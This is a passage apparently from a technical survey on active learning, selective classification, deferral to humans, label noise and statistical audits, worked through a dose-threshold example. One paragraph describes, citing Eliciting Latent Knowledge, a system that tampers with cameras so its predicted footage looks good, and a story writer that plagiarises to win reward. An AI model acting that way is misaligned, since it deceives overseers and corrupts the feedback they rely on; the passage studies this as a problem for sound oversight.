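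This is cheaper than it may sound. Since all survivors give the same answers in the agreement region, the learner can pick any one of them and estimate a single error rate per group, whatever the VC dimension. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2023 algorithm in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* needs

kdθ²(ν²/ε² + 1) + k/ε²

labels, where θ is the largest disagreement coefficient in any group. The 2025 algorithm in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* reduces this to

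θ(d + k)(ν²/ε² + 1) + kν/ε².

The last term in each expression accounts for labels in the agreement region. It is smaller in the 2025 bound because estimating a low error rate to a given precision takes fewer labels than estimating one near a half. The same paper proves that any learner restricted to returning a member of H needs on the order of kν/ε² labels in the worst case, provided ν is at least 8ε. The term disappears if ε is at least 100ν.

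With ten groups (k = 10), d = 100, θ = 2, ν = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the 2025 expression gives about 22,000 labels for the disagreement region and a million for the agreement region. The paper's passive bound, (d + k)(ν + ε)/ε², gives about 12 million. Active learning therefore still uses fewer labels, but nearly all of them are in the agreement region, where an ordinary disagreement-based learner would never request any.

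A worst-group guarantee is still relative to H. Let the groups in the running example be [0, 0.9) and [0.9, 1], with uniform inputs in each. The threshold t = 0.3 is perfect in the first group and always wrong in the second. Any threshold from about 0.93 up is wrong on two thirds of the first group and on at most two thirds of the second. These thresholds have the lowest worst-group error, so ν is 2/3. The guarantee doesn't distinguish t = 0.94, which is wrong on 60% of the second group, from t = 1, which is never wrong there. Minimizing worst-group error therefore replaces a rule that is wrong on a tenth of the population with one that is wrong on most of it.

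Each group has a perfect threshold, t = 0.3 for the first and t = 1 for the second. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* calls such problems group-realizable and solves them with about kdθ log(1/ε) labels. Its algorithm learns a hypothesis for each group, uses these hypotheses to label fresh inputs, and picks the single member of H with the lowest worst-group error on those inferred labels. In the running example, it would find two nearly perfect thresholds and then replace them with one that has a worst-group error of about 2/3. The algorithm picks a single hypothesis because the paper assumes that the system won't have access to an input's group when it is in use. In this example x reveals the group, so the designer could keep both thresholds.

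If no hypothesis is perfect within each group, the same shortcut guarantees only a worst-group error of 3ν + ε. Because the final comparison uses inferred labels, it misses each group's own mistakes, just as the 2007 algorithm did with its stored labels.

Other work compares the learner with the best hypothesis for each group separately, and lets it return a rule outside H. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) shows why a single member of H may not be enough, using a case where the best constant answer is "yes" for one group and "no" for another. In the group-realizable case, a passive learner's error in a group falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of examples from that group, so reaching 1% error takes on the order of 100 examples. In the agnostic case, its excess error falls as 1/√N, so reaching 1% excess error takes on the order of 10,000.

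The designer must still decide which groups to protect. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that a passive learner with agnostic guarantees for every group in a family needs at least on the order of (D + d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where D is the VC dimension of the family of groups. If every interval counts as a group, D is 2 and the family includes [0.9, 1], so the designer doesn't have to specify that group separately.

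### When the labels themselves are wrong

All these guarantees measure a hypothesis's error against the labels. Let λ be the probability that the label of a random input differs from the one the intended concept c assigns. A hypothesis that disagrees with the labels on a fraction ν + ε of inputs may disagree with c on a fraction as large as ν + ε + λ.

Suppose the labellers in the running example believe that a higher dose can never do harm, so they answer "yes" everywhere from 0.3 to 1. The threshold t = 0.3 then fits every label, so ν is zero. The learner returns the same threshold as before, which makes the same mistakes on [0.9, 1], but its measured error is now zero instead of 10%. Asking ten people about x = 0.95 would not reveal the mistake, because all ten would answer "yes". Switching to intervals would not help either, because [0.3, 1] also fits every label.

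Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split labelling error into parts that show when asking for another label helps. One part comes from the item, which may be ambiguous or hard to judge. Another comes from an annotator's lasting tendencies, such as a lack of expertise, and a third from passing conditions such as tiredness. Asking the same person several times averages out the effects of tiredness. Asking different people averages out their individual tendencies, unless they all lean the same way. Neither removes an error that the item causes in everyone. The researchers found evidence of all three in a dataset where several people had judged how pairs of sentences relate.

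Even random label errors can lead to wrong decisions when some mistakes cost more than others. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) shows that they bias estimated probabilities, most strongly when one answer is rare. If the true probability of "yes" is p and labellers flip each answer with probability q, the probability of a "yes" label is p + q(1 − 2p). With p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, a true risk of 1% appears as about 11%. If all mistakes cost the same, the best answer is still "no". But if missing a "yes" costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the best answer is "yes" whenever the probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. A learner trained on these labels would then answer "yes" for inputs whose true risk is far below that threshold.

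In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) study labels that are less accurate for some groups than for others. They note that no one can tell from the data alone whether labels have this problem, because it depends on what the designer wanted to predict. One example is a US healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs as a proxy for their health needs. Black patients often had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm ranked healthier white patients above sicker Black patients, and would have done so even if the costs were recorded perfectly.

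In one experiment, researchers used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which was true of about a third of the men and a tenth of the women. To simulate a different intended concept, such as deserved income, they changed women's labels to "yes" until the two rates were equal. A learner then requested up to 200 of the original labels, choosing queries partly to reduce the difference in the model's performance between men and women. Measured against the original labels, the model was more accurate for women, and the gap narrowed as the learner received more labels. But the model was less accurate for women when measured against the intended labels, and that gap widened.

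They saw the same pattern with 1,471 Twitter posts that people had labelled as offensive or not. For each post, the researchers used the label from the annotator most biased against African American English, and treated an earlier majority label as correct. Here the learner queried the posts it was least certain about. As it collected labels, the measured accuracy gap between dialects approached zero while the true gap grew. The researchers built a strong bias into both sets of labels, so the experiments show that extra labels can make matters worse without anyone noticing, but not how often this happens.

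Labellers sometimes go wrong because they can't see what matters. In an example from the MIRI talk, a system that people reward for writing good stories may plagiarise, because copying a text can be easier than detecting the copy. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a system that chooses actions by predicting what cameras and other sensors will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the predicted future looks good whatever is really happening. People who judge outcomes only from the footage would label those actions "good", and a second person watching the same footage would not correct them.

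## Deferring to a person where surviving hypotheses disagree

So far, people have supplied labels only while the system learns. A designer can also have the finished system defer to a person on any input where the surviving hypotheses disagree. When they all give an input the same label, the system acts on that label.

Researchers call it selective classification when a system defers on some inputs, and the share of inputs on which it acts is its coverage. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) applies this to a fixed pool of unlabelled inputs. The surviving hypotheses are all the classifiers that fit the queried labels and whose scores don't change too quickly between similar inputs. The system predicts only when they all give the same answer.

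### From no mistakes to the mistakes of h*

In the realizable case, any label the surviving hypotheses agree on is correct, as in CAL, so the system never makes a mistake when it acts. Its only drawback is that it defers some inputs. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows that how often it must defer depends on the star number s. If s is at most n + 1, then after n random labelled examples the best learner that never errs has a worst-case expected share of deferred inputs between s/(2e(n + 1)) and s/(n + 1). For thresholds, s is 2, so after 1,000 examples this share is at most 0.2%. For intervals, s is infinite and n + 1 replaces it in both bounds, so the share stays above 18% however many examples the learner has.

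If no hypothesis is perfect, the survivors can agree on a wrong label. Algorithms such as A² ensure only that h*, the hypothesis with the lowest error, survives with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the system gives the same label as h* whenever it doesn't defer to a person. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, call such a classifier pointwise-competitive. If several hypotheses tie for the lowest error, the classifier must match all of them, because a learner can't tell from data whether they tie or one is slightly better.

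Two bounds follow:

1. The system acts wrongly only on inputs in the agreement region that h* gets wrong. The probability of a wrong action is therefore at most ν.
2. Dividing by the coverage gives the error rate when acting, which is at most ν/coverage.

Neither bound contains ε. The classifier that A² returns can have an error of ν + ε, because it may differ from h* inside the disagreement region. If a person correctly answers every input in that region, the whole system errs on at most a fraction ν of inputs.

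### Where the mistakes fall

In the running example, the thresholds in [0.2, 0.4] survive the first round of A². A system that used the rule at that point would defer on [0.2, 0.4) and act on the other 80% of inputs. It would err on 12.5% of the inputs it acted on, as in the A² trace, which is the highest rate the second bound allows. Out of 1,000 proposed doses, a doctor would review 200, and the system would approve about 100 harmful ones among the other 800.

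Deferring at random works better than the disagreement rule. If the system uses the threshold t = 0.3 and sends the doctor a random 20% of doses, its error rate when acting is 10%, and it approves about 80 harmful doses. The disagreement rule wastes the doctor's time on doses in [0.2, 0.4), all of which t = 0.3 gets right. Someone who knew where the mistakes were could instead send the doctor only the doses in [0.9, 1], which is half as many, and the system would make no mistakes. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces* (2025) notes this weakness in the method of Gelbhart and El-Yaniv and its predecessors, whose error rate when acting is not guaranteed to be within any fixed factor of the lowest achievable.

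More generally, suppose the deferral region has mass q and h* has an error rate of e inside it. The error rate when acting is then

(ν − eq)/(1 − q),

which is below ν only if e is above ν. Deferral beats random selection only if h* errs more often in the disagreement region than elsewhere. The table applies this to three of the earlier examples. In all of them ν = 0.1, h* is the threshold t = 0.3 (tied with others in the last row), and the system defers on [0.2, 0.4).

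| Source of the errors | Error rate of h* in [0.2, 0.4) | Error rate when acting |
|---|---|---|
| The intended concept is the interval [0.3, 0.9) | 0 | 12.5% |
| Labellers give the wrong answer one time in ten | 10% | 10% |
| Labels between 0.2 and 0.4 are coin flips | 50% | 0 |

In the second row the errors are in the labels, so the system's actions are all correct by the standard of the intended concept.

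Gelbhart and El-Yaniv give an example in which misspecification turns out well. Suppose H contains only two rules, "yes below 0.1" and "yes above 0.9", and the correct answer is always "no". Both rules have an error of 0.1, so a pointwise-competitive classifier must defer wherever they differ, which is on a fifth of all inputs. On the rest, both rules correctly predict "no", so the system makes no mistakes. The two rules disagree wherever either is wrong, whereas in the interval example all the good thresholds are wrong in the same place.

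When the surviving hypotheses disagree, the labels so far don't settle which one is best. At x = 0.95 the labels do settle this, but the best hypothesis is wrong there.

### LESS and ILESS

A passive learner can also build a pointwise-competitive classifier. El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced the low-error selective strategy, or LESS, in 2011. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) credits them with the first theoretical study of selective classification in the agnostic setting. Given m labelled random inputs, LESS works as follows:

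1. Find the hypothesis ĥ that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.
2. Let V contain every hypothesis whose observed error rate is within 2σ of that of ĥ, where σ = 2√[(2d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ))/m].
3. On a new input, give the label of ĥ if all of V agrees, and otherwise defer.

With high probability, every observed error rate is within σ of the true one. The observed error rate of h* is then within 2σ of that of ĥ, so h* is in V.

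The learner can carry out step 3 without checking every hypothesis in V. Much as in the 2007 algorithm, it can search for the best hypothesis that gives the new input the opposite label to ĥ, and defer if that hypothesis's observed error is within 2σ of the lowest.

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's improved version, ILESS, changes only the width of the band in step 2. If r is the observed error rate of ĥ and A = 4d ln(16em/(dδ)), the new width is

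2A/m + √(Ar/m) + √[(A/m)(r + A/m + √(Ar/m))].

When r is zero, this is 3A/m, so the width shrinks roughly as 1/m, whereas the width in LESS always shrinks as 1/√m. The next table applies both methods to the running example with δ = 0.05, assuming that observed error rates equal true ones.

| Labelled inputs | LESS defers on | Error when acting | ILESS defers on | Error when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
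| 10,000 | 41% | 17.1% | 13% | 11.5% |
| 100,000 | 14% | 11.7% | 3.8% | 10.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8% | 10.5% | 1.2% | 10.1% |

In every cell, the system acts wrongly on 10% of all inputs. The more cautious method has the higher error rate on the inputs it acts on, because it defers inputs that h* gets right. As the data grow, both of these error rates fall toward 10%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener could bound how often LESS defers only under a "Bernstein" condition, which in its simplest form requires any hypothesis that often differs from h* to have a clearly higher error. The coin-flip example violates it, since the thresholds 0.2 and 0.4 differ on a fifth of inputs and have the same error. For ILESS, Gelbhart and El-Yaniv need no such condition. They show that it defers on a share of inputs no larger than θ(R₀) × R₀, where

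R₀ = 2ν + 11A/m + 6√(Aν/m).

The argument resembles the one that bounds the mass of A²'s disagreement region. In the running example with 100,000 labels, R₀ is about 0.26 and θ is 2, so deferral is bounded by 52% of inputs, although ILESS actually defers on 3.8%. With unlimited data, the bound falls only to 2θν, or 40%. In the two-rule example above, deferral itself stops shrinking at 2ν.

### Rare deferral, a small θ and large label savings

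Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's main theorem links deferral to active learning. For a given class, input distribution and h*, the following three conditions, each stated up to logarithmic factors, are equivalent. The conditions on deferral and labels must hold for every way of labelling the inputs that leaves h* the best hypothesis.

- After m labels, some pointwise-competitive learner defers on a share of inputs of order at most ν + 1/m.
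- The disagreement coefficient θ(r) grows no faster than a power of log(1/r).
- An active learner called Active-ILESS, after seeing m inputs, has requested at most on the order of νm + 1 labels.

The bound on ILESS shows that deferral is rare when θ is small. The argument for the converse uses a hypothesis that the learner can't yet rule out. Suppose c is the threshold t = 0.3 and the learner has 100 correct labels. At x = 0.295, c gives the label "no", while the threshold t = 0.295 gives "yes". The two thresholds differ on only 0.5% of inputs, so there is a 61% chance that none of the 100 inputs falls where they differ. In that case, the learner gets the same data as it would if the true threshold were 0.295. To match the best hypothesis in both cases, it must defer at x = 0.295.

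The same reasoning applies to every input on which some hypothesis within distance 1/m of h* disagrees with h*. At least a quarter of the time, a sample of m inputs contains none on which the two disagree, so the learner must defer on about a quarter of the region formed by these inputs, on average. If the deferral rate falls as 1/m, the mass of the region must fall at the same rate, and θ stays small.

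Active-ILESS connects deferral to label savings. It queries an input's label when its surviving hypotheses disagree and, like the 2007 algorithm, stores an inferred label when they agree. It updates the set of survivors and empties its sample each time the number of inputs reaches a power of two. Between updates, the probability of a query equals the share of inputs on which a system using the same survivors would defer. If that share is about ν + 1/m after m inputs, summing it over the m inputs gives about νm + log m queries. The number of queries since the last update also indicates how often the system would defer.

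For thresholds all three conditions hold. For intervals they fail when h* is the empty interval.

None of the conditions depends on how often h* is right. h* is the same and θ is 2 whether c is the interval [0.3, 0.9) or the threshold t = 0.3. Deferral becomes rare in both cases, but acting on the cases that aren't deferred is safe only when c is the threshold.

### Deferral at a price

Pointwise-competitive classifiers defer as often as they need to in order to match h*. The alternative is to set a price on deferral and let the learner weigh it against the risk of a mistake. Chow's risk, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed it in 1970, charges 1 for a wrong answer and ½ − p for a deferral:

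P(the system acts and is wrong) + (½ − p) × P(the system defers).

With p = 0.01, deferring counts as 0.49 of an error, slightly less than the 0.5 expected from a random guess. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, ask for a classifier whose Chow's risk is at most ν + ε. The benchmark is still the best hypothesis in H, which never defers.

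They illustrate the advantage of deferring with a problem that has a single input, whose label is "yes" with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε. A learner that must answer "yes" or "no" needs on the order of 1/ε² labels to find out which answer is better. A learner that always defers has a risk of ½ − p, while the better answer has a risk of ½ − ε. Its excess risk is therefore ε − p, which is below the target of ε, so it succeeds without requesting any labels.

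Deferral also avoids Kääriäinen's lower bound for misspecification. In the earlier example with billions of cells, both hypotheses have error rates above 0.49. If each deferral counts as 0.49 of an error, deferring everywhere gives a lower loss than either hypothesis and requires no labels.

The general method is to find pairs of hypotheses that have similar errors but often disagree. A learner can combine two such hypotheses into a "mid-point" classifier, which predicts their shared label where they agree and defers where they differ. Where they differ, exactly one is wrong, so their average loss is ½, and deferring lowers the loss by p. The Chow's risk of the mid-point classifier is therefore the average error of the pair minus p times the probability that they disagree. In the coin-flip example, the thresholds 0.2 and 0.4 each have an error of 0.1. Their mid-point classifier has a Chow's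 risk of 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.098, slightly better than the best threshold.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy build this into a disagreement-based learner. In each round it does the following:

1. Draw twice as many unlabelled inputs as in the last round, and request labels for those in the disagreement region.
2. Drop the hypotheses that do clearly worse than the best one on these labels.
3. Measure the largest share of the inputs on which any two survivors disagree.
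4. If this share is large compared with the sampling error, stop and return the mid-point classifier with the lowest observed Chow's risk. Otherwise start the next round.

If the learner stops early, the mid-point classifier has a lower risk than h*. If it doesn't, the surviving hypotheses stay close together and the disagreement region shrinks as it would in an easy problem. The number of labels is of order dθ/p², times logarithmic factors in 1/ε, with θ evaluated at ε/p. For thresholds, this number grows only like log²(1/ε), whatever the distribution of inputs and labels. But 1/p² is 100 when a deferral incurs a loss of 0.4 and 10,000 when the loss is 0.49, so in the second case the savings appear only when ε is very small.

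Ordinary labelling mistakes cause little needless deferral. If labellers answer wrongly one time in ten and H contains the intended concept, the learner defers on at most a 5ε fraction of inputs for any p up to 0.2.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy call pointwise competitiveness "quite restrictive" and not always desirable, especially where h* differs from the Bayes classifier. In the running example, a pointwise-competitive system can answer "yes" or defer at x = 0.95, but it cannot answer "no", even though "no" is correct and every labeller would say so.

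Their own learner can depart from h*, but it gains nothing in this example. A mid-point classifier defers only between two thresholds. It cannot defer on [0.9, 1] and still answer "yes" at every dose that works, because it would need one threshold at or below 0.3 and another at 1, and would then defer on all of [0.3, 1]. The threshold t = 0.3 with no deferral has a lower risk than any mid-point classifier, and it still meets the target of ν + ε.

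With a penalty of 0.49 for deferring, a mistake counts about as much as two deferrals, which is far too low a ratio for a harmful dose. Jiang studies the whole range of penalties in the realizable case, for a scoring rule that penalises language models for wrong answers but not for abstaining. If a mistake counts as much as K abstentions, the option to abstain can lower the worst-case risk by a factor of at most K/2, so it brings no benefit until K exceeds 2. At a penalty of 0.49 this factor is about 1.02, so the large savings Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy find come from labels that H can't predict. When K is 10, the gain can approach the limit of 5 for thresholds, but for intervals it remains a small constant factor once the sample is large.

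In the running example, deferring on every input has a lower risk than h* if the penalty for a mistake is more than ten times the penalty for a deferral. Deferring only on [0.2, 0.4) has a higher risk than h* for any positive deferral penalty.

### Deferring when the probability is near one half

*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) presents a faster, regression-based method. It keeps all the functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one, which gives each input a range of plausible probabilities that its label is "yes". If the whole range lies within γ of one half, the classifier defers and the learner requests no label. If the range lies entirely on one side of one half, the classifier gives that answer. The learner queries only the remaining inputs.

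If the class contains the true probability function, this classifier defers only where the true probability is within γ of one half. Zhu and Nowak call this property proper abstention. It keeps the learner from requesting labels for points whose labels are nearly random, and it spares people from reviewing easy cases.

The benchmark is a rule that never defers, because matching the best rule that may defer would eliminate the savings in labels. A learner would have to tell whether a probability is just above or just below ½ − γ, where deferring becomes the better choice, and that takes on the order of 1/ε² labels.

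The method's guarantee holds only when misspecification is small. Let κ be the largest gap, over all inputs, between the true probability and the closest function in the class. This gap adds a term of order κ to the excess error, so Zhu and Nowak give a guarantee only when κ is at most ε, the excess error the designer will accept. In the running example, suppose the class consists of all non-decreasing functions. The true probability drops from 1 to 0 at x = 0.9, so every non-decreasing function is off by at least 0.5 on one side of the drop. Therefore κ is 0.5, and the guarantee applies only if the designer will accept an excess error of 0.5 or more. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's method has no such limit, but it requires searches that are computationally hard even for linear classifiers.

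Proper abstention would not help with inputs in [0.9, 1]. The true probability of a "yes" there is zero, so these inputs are easy for anyone who knows the concept, and a properly abstaining classifier must act on them instead of deferring.

### The standard of no significant mistakes

Taylor and colleagues discuss deferral under the name "inductive ambiguity identification", the problem of recognising when the training data don't determine how to classify a new input. Their goal is a system that eventually makes no significant mistakes. They illustrate the problem with a parable about an army classifier meant to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the training pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Ideally, a classifier would detect that its training data included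 no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and defer to a person.

The disagreement rule does this if the class contains both explanations. For a bright picture of an American tank, a hypothesis based on brightness and one based on tank type predict different labels, so the system defers. If every surviving hypothesis depends on brightness, they all predict "Soviet", and the system acts.

Taylor and colleagues consider a framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows") that comes close to their standard. MIRI's talk presents it as a game in which a true model assigns each input a probability of "yes" and inputs can arrive in any order. For each input, the learner either states a probability or defers and sees a label. It loses if it ever states a probability off by more than ε or exceeds a limit on deferrals. A learner that answers only when all plausible models nearly agree can win with high probability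 if H is a small finite set or a low-dimensional linear class.

This holds only if H contains the true model. In the running example, once a learner has seen a "yes" at 0.5, every threshold that fits the data predicts "yes" at 0.95, so the learner answers "yes" there and loses. Taylor and colleagues mention an agnostic version of KWIK by Szita and Szepesvári, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues would like a learner to detect when none of its hypotheses fits the world well and to flag the affected predictions, which a rule based only on disagreement among the surviving hypotheses can't do.

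In *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, Montasser (2026) does not assume that H contains a correct hypothesis or that all inputs come from one distribution. An adversary may insert any inputs it likes among the random ones and may choose every label. The learner is penalized for deferring on random inputs but not on inserted ones, and it never learns which are which. Montasser's algorithm uses pairs of rules that bracket the hypotheses in H, acts where the two rules in a pair agree, and gives less weight to pairs that have made mistakes. Over T inputs, it can limit deferrals on random inputs and mistakes beyond those of the best hypothesis to about T^(2/3) each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

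The benchmark is still the best hypothesis, h*. With a million random inputs from the running example, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and h* makes about 100,000 mistakes, so the guarantee allows the learner about 110,000. About 100,000 inputs fall in [0.9, 1], and the learner may defer on only about 10,000, so it must act on most of them. Montasser also considers a stricter benchmark that counts h*'s mistakes only on inputs where the learner acts, but most of those mistakes still count because the learner acts on most of [0.9, 1].

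According to Taylor and colleagues, being right about 95% of the time is not enough when a single error could be highly undesirable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. The learner can ask a mentor what to do. They assume that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as good for similar inputs, so the learner can reuse the mentor's advice on those inputs.

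Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner in this model must either query the mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that is learnable in the standard online sense, the rate of queries can fall to zero while the learner's total chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have permanent effects. The running example doesn't meet the requirement that the class contain the mentor's rule, because the doctor follows an interval and the learner knows only thresholds.

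A bound of ν on the rate of wrong actions is enough when mistakes are recoverable and their harms add up. If a system misfiles 1% of web pages and each error wastes a few seconds of someone's time, the designer can multiply the two and decide whether the lost time is acceptable. The bound is also enough when serious mistakes are so rare that none is likely over the system's lifetime. Keeping the chance of any wrong action below 1% over a million independent inputs requires a ν of about 10⁻⁸. Confirming an error rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300 million randomly sampled labeled examples, with no errors on any of them. In the running example, ν is 0.1, and the chance of at least one wrong action exceeds one half by the seventh input.

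## Finding mistakes that all surviving hypotheses share

After A² finishes its first round on the running example, neither its queries nor disagreement-based deferral will expose the shared mistake on [0.9, 1]. To find it, the designer must get labels from the agreement region some other way.

### Random audits

The simplest way to find these mistakes is to draw random inputs from the agreement region and have a person label them. The surviving thresholds are wrong on 12.5% of that region, so the probability that an audit of n inputs includes no mistake is 0.875ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 23. A² used about 6,000 labels in its first round alone, so the audit adds almost nothing to the total.

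Lower error rates need larger audits. If the true error rate is p, then n independent random inputs contain no mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean audit therefore rules out a rate of p or more, with confidence 1 − δ, if

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)).

With δ = 0.05, this is close to 3/p, an approximation called the rule of three. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) uses the formula to plan several audits at once, dividing δ equally among them so that the chance of any false certificate stays at 5%. A designer could certify ten groups of patients separately this way.

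| Error rate to rule out | Clean labels for a single audit | Clean labels for each of ten audits |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23 | 40 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 5.3 million |

At one label a minute, three million labels would take 25 years of full-time work.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds a similar limit for tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. Kaur asks how far a result shifts the odds between two possible failure rates. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 trials without a failure reduce the odds in favour of the higher rate to about a fourteenth of what they were. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result reduces the odds only to 0.77 times what they were.

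A system with an error rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing an audit of 299 labels without an error. Passing does not give the probability that the error rate is below 1%, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out about audits of a detector for AI-written text. The paper requires the auditor to fix the sample size in advance and to use data that played no part in training. If a designer repeats failed audits without changing the system, a system with a 1% error rate has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten audits. The audited items must also be independent, and texts by the same author may not be.

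An audit that allows no errors often rejects good systems. A system with an error rate of 0.5% passes the 299-label audit only 22% of the time. A designer can instead plan for 473 labels, which certify an error rate below 1% even if one of them reveals an error. Audits also become less reliable as conditions change. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) shows that if the error rate may have risen since the audit by as much as the risk limit, even an error-free audit of past cases cannot certify the current rate.

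### Selection with guaranteed risk

An audit can only accept or reject a finished system. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use labelled data to adjust how often the system defers until its error rate is acceptable. Their procedure, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), starts from a trained classifier, a score for its confidence on each input, a target error rate and m fresh labelled inputs:

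1. Sort the m inputs by confidence and choose a cut-off in the middle.
2. Count the classifier's mistakes on the inputs at or above the cut-off.
3. From this count, compute an upper bound on the true error rate above the cut-off.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower cut-off, so that the system acts more often. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. After log₂ m steps, rounded up, return the last cut-off and its bound.

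The bound in step 3 is the error rate at which the probability of seeing so few mistakes equals δ divided by the number of steps. With no mistakes, it reduces to the audit formula. If the search takes ten steps and δ is 0.05, certifying an error rate of at most 1% requires 528 examples above the cut-off with no mistakes, as in the last column of the table.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds hold at every cut-off the search tries. The theorem assumes nothing about the hypothesis class or the quality of the confidence score. It bounds how often the system's actions conflict with the labels, whereas LESS only ensures that those actions match h*.

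Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a neural network that misclassified about 6.5% of them. They set a target error of 1% and δ = 0.001, and used about 5,000 labelled images to choose the cut-off. On separate test images, the system gave predictions for 79%, and 0.92% of those predictions were wrong.

The result depends heavily on how well the confidence score ranks the inputs. In the running example, suppose confidence is the distance from the threshold t = 0.3. The system is then most confident about doses in [0.9, 1], where it is always wrong. Its error rate is 10% if it acts on everything, 25% if it acts only at distances of 0.3 or more, and 100% at distances of 0.6 or more. No cut-off meets a target of 5%. SGR keeps raising the cut-off until the system acts only on the dose nearest 1, and then returns a bound of 100%.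 Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that a badly skewed score can leave the bound far from the target, so a designer has to check the bound before using the system.

Agreement among the surviving thresholds doesn't work as a confidence score either, because the error rate where they agree is 12.5%. A better score would be the share of nearby labelled inputs whose labels match the classifier's prediction. Doses in [0.9, 1] would then rank last, and with enough labels SGR could meet a 1% error target while acting on about 90% of inputs.

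*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes the same procedure for deciding which machine-made labels to accept without a human check. The procedure would have revealed the wrong "yes" labels above 0.9 that the 2007 algorithm inferred, if people had labelled a random sample of the inputs for comparison.

### Reliable agnostic learning

SGR takes the classifier as given. Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, train two classifiers for the purpose, each of which almost never makes one kind of mistake. A hypothesis is positive-reliable if it never predicts "yes" when the label is "no", and negative-reliable if it never predicts "no" when the label is "yes". The method has three steps:

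1. Learn a classifier h₊ that gives a false "yes" on at most a fraction ε/4 of inputs, and misses at most ε/4 more positives than the best positive-reliable hypothesis in H.
2. Learn h₋ in the same way with the two labels exchanged.
3. Where h₊ and h₋ give the same label, act on it. Otherwise defer.

The system wrongly answers "yes" only when h₊ gives a false "yes", and wrongly answers "no" only when h₋ misses a positive. Each of these errors happens on at most ε/4 of inputs, so the system acts wrongly on at most ε/2 of them, however poor H is. A poor H makes the system defer more often instead. The system acts correctly almost as often as the best pair of perfectly reliable hypotheses in H would.

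In the running example, the only positive-reliable threshold is t = 1, which predicts "no" almost everywhere, because any lower threshold would approve some harmful doses. The best negative-reliable threshold is t = 0.3. The two thresholds agree on "no" below 0.3 and differ on the rest, so the ideal system automatically rejects 30% of doses, always correctly, and sends the other 70% to the doctor. The disagreement rule sent only 20% to the doctor but approved about 100 harmful doses in every 1,000.

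This guarantee requires H to contain reliable hypotheses. Kalai and colleagues note that any class containing the rule "always no" has a positive-reliable member. If H contains only the thresholds from 0.2 to 0.4, all of them approve the doses in [0.9, 1], so H has no positive-reliable hypothesis to compare h₊ with.

Label noise can make the system defer on every input. If c is the threshold t = 0.3 and labellers give the wrong answer one time in ten, only the constant rules are reliable with respect to the labels, so the system always defers. Kalai and colleagues therefore also study a tolerant version, in which the designer allows a set rate of each kind of mistake. In the noisy example, t = 0.3 becomes acceptable again if the designer allows false "yes" answers on 7% of inputs and misses on 3%. In the interval example, t = 0.3 becomes acceptable only if the designer allows false "yes"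 answers on 10% of inputs.

To build h₊ from an ordinary agnostic learner, Kalai and colleagues change the training labels. They keep each "yes" with probability ½ + ε/4 and otherwise change it to "no". Finding a true positive now lowers the measured error by only ε/2, while a false "yes" still raises it by 1. With ε = 0.01, accepting a false "yes" lowers the measured error overall only if doing so adds more than 200 true positives.

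This reduction needs a very large number of labels because the ordinary learner must reach an excess error of ε²/2. For thresholds with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the earlier formula for passive learning gives about 1.6 billion labels. A learner that can search H directly needs far fewer. It can discard every hypothesis with a false "yes" in the sample, then choose the remaining hypothesis with the fewest misses.

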